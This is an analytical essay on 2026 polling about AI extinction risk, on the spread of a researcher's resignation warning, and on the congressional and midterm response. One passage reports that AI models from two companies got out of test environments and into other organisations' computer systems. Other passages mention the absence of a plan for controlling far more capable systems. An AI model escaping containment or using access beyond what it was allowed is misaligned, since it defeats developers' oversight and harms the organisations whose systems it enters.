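| The Argument | 29 May – 3 June 2026; 3,008 registered voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| YouGov | 31 March – 2 April 2026; 1,099 adult citizens | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| Yahoo News | October 2025; 1,770 adults | AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| Politico | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
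| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026; adults | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

Much of this spread probably comes from how the questions are worded. People can more easily agree that AI "could" threaten humanity than that it "will" end it. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported a YouGov poll in which about three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans believed AI could someday pose a threat to human existence. A few months later, only 43% of adults told YouGov they were concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race.

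The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. One respondent may use it to mean that extinction is likely, and another to mean that it would be terrible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can truthfully answer "very concerned", just as a parent can worry about a rare disease.

Pollsters also differ in how they treat people who have no opinion. In YouGov's April survey, 18% chose "not sure", while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. If we leave out the unsure people, YouGov's 45% becomes

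45 / (45 + 38) ≈ 54%

where 38 is the percentage who were not very or not at all concerned. This narrows the gap with Quinnipiac from 28 points to 19. The softer wording may explain much of the rest, but so could a real increase in fear between April and September.

A pollster who names a danger also prompts people to think about it, and they can easily agree that it is worrying. In 2023 YouGov asked how likely various causes were to wipe out humanity. Of those polled, 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to do so, 25% said the same of an alien invasion, and 62% said it of an act of God. If everyone who said yes to aliens would have said yes to anything, only 19% of the public would have had a belief specifically about AI. That assumption is extreme, since some people may sincerely fear aliens, but the calculation suggests how much unconsidered agreement a closed question could collect.

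Answers can also be inconsistent. Anyone who fears that AI will end humanity should also fear that some technology will. Yet when YouGov asked about "a technology" in early 2026, 41% were concerned, and when it asked about AI a few weeks later, 45% were. The difference is small enough to be chance, but more people should have been concerned about the broader danger.

Polls can discourage easy agreement by limiting how many answers people can choose. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) describes a British survey that lets people pick at most three likely causes of human extinction. Only 5% chose robots or AI in 2016, but YouGov reported a 10-point increase in 2023. Because the limit makes people choose among risks, this increase is better evidence of a change in opinion than a rise in general worry would be.

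The answer options also affect poll results on AI policy. In the Politico poll, 48% preferred pausing AI development and 31% preferred continuing it. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% wanted companies to slow down and only 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted slower development rather than a halt. Some of Politico's 48% might therefore have chosen slower development if the poll had offered it.

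Some changes in wording make little difference to a poll's result. In 2023 YouGov asked three groups whether they supported a six-month pause on some AI development. Support was 58% when the question included no arguments, 61% when it included one in favour, and 60% when it included arguments on both sides.

### Did the warnings of September 2026 raise concern?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning that spread around the world. A SmarterArticles essay said belief in the danger then "rose on cue", citing 53% in an earlier Yahoo News survey and 63% in Politico's poll the following week. But Yahoo News asked whether AI was likely to destroy humanity, while Politico's 63% includes people who saw only a moderate risk, so the 10-point difference could appear even if nobody had changed their mind.

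Quinnipiac asked an identical question before and after the resignation. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives did not rise between March (55%) and September (53%). But a person could become much more afraid of extinction without expecting more harm in daily life, so these figures don't show whether that fear grew.

YouGov's reports, by contrast, suggest that concern about AI is rising. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a survey from 18–21 September, and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after the warnings. Concern may well have risen, but a change since the spring could have begun before Coxon resigned. These polls cannot measure how much fear of extinction rose after 8 September, if it rose at all.

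### What voters put first

Concern about extinction has so far translated into very little salience. In the poll by The Argument, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their two top issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction and still left AI out. So the share who expected extinction and also made AI a priority was about

27% − 25% = 2%

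That is around 7% of the voters who expected extinction. The other 4% of voters who prioritised AI were among the 73% who did not expect extinction, and made up about 5% of that group. Rounding makes these figures imprecise, but voters who expected AI to end humanity seem to have been hardly more likely than others to treat it as a top issue. Many of those who prioritised AI must have had other reasons, such as jobs.

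Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger will remain theoretical to voters until they see effects in their own lives. He compares it to abortion, where polls did not show how strongly voters would react until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. If he is right, AI could rise quickly from its low ranking after a visible disaster. The poll came three months before Coxon's resignation, so it can't show whether the warnings made AI a voting issue in the autumn.

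Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reported on an October poll by Reuters and Ipsos in which most voters also wanted new regulations for AI. Closed questions like these do not measure how much AI matters to voters compared with other issues. Those voters may still choose candidates for their positions on prices or health care.

An issue's absence from a poll is also not good evidence of low salience, because respondents can't pick a worry that isn't on the list. SmarterArticles points out that AI was missing from the 16 problems Gallup asked Americans about in March 2026, but that omission reflects Gallup's choice of questions rather than the public's priorities.

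### Differences by party and country

Fear of extinction from AI has come to divide Americans by politics since 2023. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

This resembles what Guber found for climate change, where the parties moved apart as people learned their leaders' positions. President Trump has dismissed fears of extinction, which may have kept conservatives' concern from rising. Liberals may also have become more suspicious of AI because his administration promotes it, or because they distrust the companies' owners. The figures don't distinguish between these explanations, and some people may have changed their political label since 2023.

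The size of the partisan divide depends on the question. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Trump's. When YouGov asked later that month about the risks of AI in general, 53% of Democrats called them very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. Republicans seem more willing to accept that AI could cause a catastrophe than to treat it as a serious problem.

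Regulation still has support in both parties. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and found that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Annenberg also asked whether Harris would have handled eight issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, Democrats were 65 points more likely than Republicans to say yes. That gap was large, but it was the smallest of the eight. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points.

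Americans are more pessimistic about AI than people in most other countries. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) surveyed 32 countries and found that Americans were the most likely to expect AI to damage their country's economy. People in Canada, Australia and Britain were also more nervous and less excited than most. Dreksler and colleagues note that people in China and India are often more optimistic than those in Britain or the United States.

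We can't tell from a country's optimism about AI whether its people fear extinction. Chinese participants in the study by Coleman and colleagues gave human extinction from any cause a higher probability than Americans did, so people may welcome a technology and still think humanity's future is precarious.

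## Comparing public warnings about AI, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, several people who build advanced AI warned that it could end in catastrophe. Some were far better known than Coxon, yet his warning reached a much larger audience within a day. Comparing these warnings may show what determines how far a warning spreads, apart from its argument, although polls can't show how much Coxon's resignation frightened the public.

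### Six warnings in 40 months

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Later that month, hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that put the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. In May 2024, Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". That July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the American government to support ways of slowing automated AI development.

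Coxon had spent about three years doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI's developers sincerely feared it could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, he thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first".

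### Checking the view counts

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which Fortune published two days after Coxon's post, reports 6.1 million views for Leike's post, about 1 million for Sharma's in its first 48 hours, and more than 100 million for Coxon's. These figures are worth checking again because Fortune disclosed that its journalists had used generative AI as a research tool for the article, although it said an editor had verified the information.

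Other reporters support the figure for Coxon. Axios' *Scoop* put it at over 115 million views. In *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Huamani (2026) wrote for the Associated Press that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. "People" is probably too strong, because someone who sees a post three times may add three views. The figures for Leike and Sharma come only from Fortune's article, which doesn't give the period that Leike's figure covers.

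Even a large error would not change the ranking. If Leike's true figure were five times as high, or about 30 million, Coxon's would still be more than three times that. Counts of the July letter's signatories also vary, from 1,171 to Nolan's "more than 1,300", perhaps because people kept signing.

Lichtenberg's description of Leike's post as "nearly identical" to Coxon's is harder to accept. The warnings came from similar people but differed in content. Leike complained about his employer's priorities, which a reader could take as a dispute inside a company, while Coxon said that everyone might die, and roughly when.

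### What was different in September

**Colleagues backed Coxon.** Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for controlling systems far more capable than people. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reported that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Support from people who were keeping their jobs made the warning harder to dismiss as one unhappy employee's complaint.

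But current staff, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, had already signed the July letter, so support from insiders wasn't enough to produce a response like September's. It may have mattered more that Hubinger and Marks were answering a particular claim about extinction, while the letter's signers had called for research into ways of slowing down.

Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation, though he still held shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares may have made him more believable in later interviews, but it doesn't explain well why his post drew attention on the first night, because Axios reported it as a new disclosure after the post had already spread.

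**Coxon's readers had a recent example to think of.** During the summer OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that some of their models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' computer systems. Marks pointed to these incidents in his thread. They fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event because they revealed the possibility of greater harm. Leike and Sharma had no comparable incidents to point to, whereas the July letter came out after the first disclosures.

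**Company heads were also warning about AI.** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other OpenAI leaders had issued warnings a few days before Coxon resigned. Then Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a post about "serious" risks, and by 16 September top executives were calling for a slowdown, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). The later statements can't explain the first night either, but they probably kept the subject in the news, which makes it hard to credit Coxon alone for anything that happened after the first few days.

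**The public was already angry about data centres.** These are the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI. Lichtenberg reports that three organisations tracking opinion all found a shift from a roughly even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity bills. In two other polls, at least 71% opposed having a data centre nearby, a higher share than opposed a nuclear plant. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of the year.

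Lichtenberg thinks this anger gave Coxon a receptive audience that earlier warnings had lacked. Sagan's article on nuclear winter also appeared during a mass movement. But antinuclear protesters already feared nuclear war, while people who oppose data centres mostly fear higher bills, noise, pollution and heavy use of water. On 18 July a conservative group called Humans First coordinated 142 protests in 42 states, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. It asked only for each community to have the right to decide, not for a national or state ban, and people can support that demand without thinking about extinction.

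The anger could still have helped by making people distrust AI companies and more willing to believe the worst of them. Researchers could test this by checking whether Coxon's post spread further in towns that were fighting a data centre than in similar towns that were not, or by comparing countries. British politicians also reacted within about two days, and a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), so local American disputes can't be the whole explanation.

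### What one comparison can separate

The table shows the main differences. A dash means Lichtenberg gives no view count, or mentions no public support from people still working at the companies.

| Warning | Message | Support from serving staff | After the 2026 incidents | After opinion turned on data centres | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, May 2023 | AI is advancing faster than he had expected | – | No | No | – |
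| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Extinction risk should be a global priority | Yes | No | No | – |
| Leike, May 2024 | OpenAI puts products before safety | – | No | No | 6.1 million |
| Sharma, February 2026 | The world is in peril | – | No | As it was turning | About 1 million |
| Staff letter, July 2026 | Develop ways to slow automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Coxon, September 2026 | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Yes | Yes | Yes | Over 100 million |

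Seniority does not explain which warnings won attention. Hinton is a Nobel laureate, and Leike was more senior than Coxon, who was 28 and had been at Anthropic for four months. The argument's novelty does not explain it either, because the 2023 statement had already warned of extinction.

The staff letter is the most informative row because it had the same three advantages as Coxon's post but drew a smaller response. It lacked a named person who had quit a job and said plainly that people might die. Leike and Sharma had also quit, but neither made such a blunt claim, and both left before the recent incidents. Coxon may therefore have succeeded because he was the first to combine all of these. With only one such case, we can't tell whether every part was necessary. We also can't separate the effect of the incidents from that of the anger over data centres, because both were absent in 2024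 and present by September 2026.

### How a small difference becomes a hundredfold one

A gap of a hundred to one seems to call for a powerful cause. On social media it may not need one. Suppose an author's followers supply the first 100,000 views of a post, and each view leads on average to R more, because some readers share it. Total views are then

100,000 × (1 + R + R² + R³ + …) = 100,000 / (1 − R)

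as long as R is below 1.

| Further views caused by each view (R) | Total views |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 million |
| 0.984 | About 6 million |
| 0.999 | 100 million |

These values of R are invented, and in reality R falls as a post runs out of new readers. But the calculation shows that the most successful post needs only 11% more sharing per view than the least successful one to get a hundred times as many views. Any of the explanations above could have produced that difference in sharing, and so could luck, such as a celebrity sharing the post in its first hour or a slow news day.

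A cascade would add to the effect. X displays view and repost counts, so later readers can see that a post has already impressed many others and may share it for that reason. As Lichtenberg points out, the size of Coxon's audience is therefore no evidence that he is more likely to be right than Sharma or Hinton. A cascade is also compatible with the other explanations, because it starts more easily in an audience that already distrusts AI companies.

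Data on who shared the post, and when, could separate some of these causes, including support from colleagues and chance, which total view counts can't distinguish. Support from colleagues would look important if sharing took off only after Hubinger replied, while chance would look more important if it took off after one very popular account passed the post on.

### Did an extinction message work after all?

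In the test of 18 messages in October 2025, those about extinction were the least compelling. Eleven months later, a post on X about extinction became one of the most widely seen warnings about AI. The two results are compatible, because users of X saw a warning from a named insider and didn't have to rank it against messages about other harms. Views also don't measure agreement, since people who shared the post to mock it added to its view count.

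Public opinion may also have changed since the test, which came before the summer's incidents and before most Americans opposed data centres. Repeating it with the same messages would show whether extinction now ranks higher. Adding a version attributed to someone who had quit an AI company would show how much the speaker matters.

Some people also seem to have heard Coxon's warning as one about children, a theme that did well in the test. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes Molly Kinder reading the posts on her way home from taking her children to school. "I immediately reacted to it as a mother," she said. Kinder runs an organisation that studies AI's effects on jobs, so she is not a typical parent, but her reaction suggests why the deadline mattered. Unlike a warning about humanity's long-term future, a warning about the end of the decade concerns particular people,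 such as a four-year-old who will then be in primary school.

### The response in Washington

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, describes a rush of proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a bipartisan special committee, and Republican Representative Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session of Congress. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell".

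Republican leaders, who controlled the timetable, gave no sign that they considered the matter pressing, and the House was due to sit for only four more days before the election. Speaker Mike Johnson planned to bring only one related bill to a vote, on data centres. Many Democrats spoke of AI as a task for 2027.

One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," but supported a special committee because it would save the lawmaker's own staff from learning the subject. This illustrates Hilgartner and Bosk's concept of limited carrying capacity. A new committee adds capacity to handle a problem, so even a sceptic with a busy office may welcome it. Other members disliked the idea because it might take over matters their own committees handle.

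Several of the measures people discussed in September predated Coxon's warning. By early August, members of the House had introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government suspend AI models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk, and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. Newspapers had also reported before September that the United States and China were planning talks on AI. When the talks began that month, they could easily have looked like a response to the alarm.

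The states had acted even earlier. New York had passed the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and its governor, Kathy Hochul, had imposed a one-year moratorium on large new data centres. An AI company was already challenging California's transparency rules in court. Before the middle of June, the Center for AI Safety had titled an issue of its newsletter "AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream" (*AI Safety Newsletter*, 2026). The shift was well under way before September, so an account that starts then would wrongly credit it to Coxon.

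The clearest new step was an accord with the White House, which six AI companies had signed by 13 October, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. The accord is a promise rather than a law, and its value depends on what the companies do afterwards. Congress had still not passed the FRONTIER Act or the AI Kill Switch Act by early December.

### What voters did in November

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. *The AI backlash needs a plan* (Newton, 2026) reports that exit polls pointed mainly to prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more people said the same of other issues. Since voters could pick any number of factors, the 56% is closer to a measure of concern than of salience. Hiscott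 and Hendrycks concluded that AI's effect on the congressional results was unclear, even though they write for an organisation that campaigns on AI risk and had an incentive to claim more.

Some winning candidates campaigned on data centres. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa called for an immediate moratorium and defeated Governor Greg Abbott, who had himself moved to restrict new projects over the summer. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown defeated Senator Jon Husted after calling him "the face of data centers". Both winners were Democrats in an exceptionally good year for their party, so we can't tell whether they needed the issue to win.

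Local ballot measures are better evidence because they asked voters directly about data centres. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, counted 41 and reports that all but one went against the industry. This sample is biased too, since towns that hold such votes are likely to be ones where many people already object to a data centre. Still, 40 out of 41 is lopsided, and voters approved outright bans as well as mild restrictions.

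These votes could slow the development of advanced AI more than anything Congress did that autumn. Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of the planned expansion in American data centre capacity, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026). Developers may build elsewhere, but the measures show that people who want lower electricity bills can restrict the industry without agreeing with Coxon. They also fit the message test, because the everyday harm led to binding rules, whereas most responses to the warning about extinction were statements.

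### Campaign money

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence the elections through super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Their best-known target was Alex Bores, a supporter of the RAISE Act who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in New York in June. Groups linked to OpenAI attacked him while groups linked to Anthropic defended him, and together they spent more than $15 million (WYSU, 2026).

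Bores lost, but opponents of regulation gained little from the result. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favours regulation, said that Bores had been polling in single digits until the attacks began and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. If he is right, the industry's advertisements made Bores better known. But supporters also spent millions of dollars on Bores's behalf, which could account for some of the rise.

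In November the same industry group, Leading the Future, lost in South Carolina, which Hashim describes as the only competitive race it entered. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs also lost. Tomorrow Together, which supports candidates who favour regulating AI and data centres, won all six races in which it spent money.

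Six out of six is less impressive than it sounds. If each of its candidates had an 80% chance of winning without any help, the group would have won every race about a quarter of the time:

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

In a landslide, well-chosen Democrats may have had better odds than that. Even so, Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that the well-funded groups struggled to turn spending into victories, and Hashim expects members of Congress to fear them less as a result.

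Hashim predicts that Congress will pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act early in 2027. The morning after the midterm election, he thought Democrats might hold 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. They would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. As Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, President Trump can still veto federal legislation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so even with every Democrat in favor, the bill would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim thinks the defeat might persuade Trump to sign a bill, but he admits that nothing about Trump is certain.

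### Has attention faded?

In September, some politicians sounded like the public in the second stage of Downs's issue-attention cycle, when people are alarmed but confident of a quick solution. Representative Greg Landsman contrasted AI with the national debt, which he said would take decades and great courage to fix. "This is so straightforward," he said of regulating AI. If Downs is right, interest will fall as the costs become clear.

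The rise in attention is well documented. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in attention to AI risk after Coxon's post, but it was written only a week later, too early to show a decline. CNN was still reporting on frightened parents on 28 September, and commentators were still arguing with Coxon in October, but individual articles can't show how much total coverage had fallen by then.

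A proper test would need weekly counts of searches or news stories about extinction and loss of control, from before September until after the election. Counting all stories about AI would mislead, because coverage of the campaign over data centres would hide any fall in coverage of extinction. The starting level also matters. If newspapers published 100 stories a week on extinction before Coxon resigned, 1,000 at the peak and 200 in December, coverage would have fallen by 80% from its peak but still be double its starting level. Downs expected attention to fall but stay higher than before, so only a return to 100 or a lasting plateau near 1,000 would count against his prediction.

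No one has yet asked the public to make sacrifices for slower AI development, so Downs's third stage has hardly begun. Any decline in public attention during the election campaign would therefore suggest that other news had crowded out AI.

### Is the alarm marketing?

Many critics think the warnings serve the companies. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that saying AI could end humanity also advertises how powerful it is. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry itself has imposed the story of AI destroying humanity. Others add that strict rules would suit the largest companies, because smaller rivals could not afford to follow them. The timing gives critics some support, since Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion and OpenAI was planning its own public offering.

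In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) calls the practice "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a technology. He complains that Coxon gave little detail about how AI would kill everyone and that journalists rarely asked for any. He also says that earlier alarms have not come true.

The last point is weaker than it looks. If the risk is 10% over ten years and spread evenly, the chance of getting through any three years safely is

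0.9^(3/10) ≈ 97%

Three years without a catastrophe are therefore almost as likely if Hubinger is right as if there is no danger. Jones's complaint about missing detail is stronger. Much of the fear concerns AI systems that improve themselves without human help. No company had announced a working system of this kind, though Anthropic and OpenAI were already using AI to automate parts of their research, according to SiliconANGLE.

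The usual reply is that the people giving the warnings are sincere. Coxon wrote that his was "not a marketing stunt", and he gave up his Anthropic shares, although he would still benefit if OpenAI rose in value. Journalists at Axios said they had spoken to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly frightened, but conceded that outsiders can't check such vague warnings. Hubinger's statement would work poorly as advertising, since few customers want a product whose makers say they have no plan to control its successors.

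A survey of AI researchers from the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, is another reason to doubt that marketing created the fear. Nolan notes that the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5%, and at 10% when the question specified losing control of AI. The survey covered the wider field of machine learning, so its results didn't depend on the staff of two companies that were about to sell shares.

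In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, separates whether people who warn about AI are sincere from whether they are right. He rejects the idea that AI will wipe out humanity by 2030 and thinks constant talk of it has done harm. But he credits Coxon with showing what people inside the companies think, and defends him against false claims that he was a Democratic operative.

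The investor Azeem Azhar proposed using Anthropic's share prospectus, the document in which a company must describe its risks to investors, to test the company's sincerity. He argued that if Anthropic believed its own warnings, the prospectus had to include the risk of extinction. Omitting the risk would suggest that the company did not take it seriously or was hiding it, but including it would be much weaker evidence of sincerity, because companies routinely list remote dangers to protect themselves from lawsuits.
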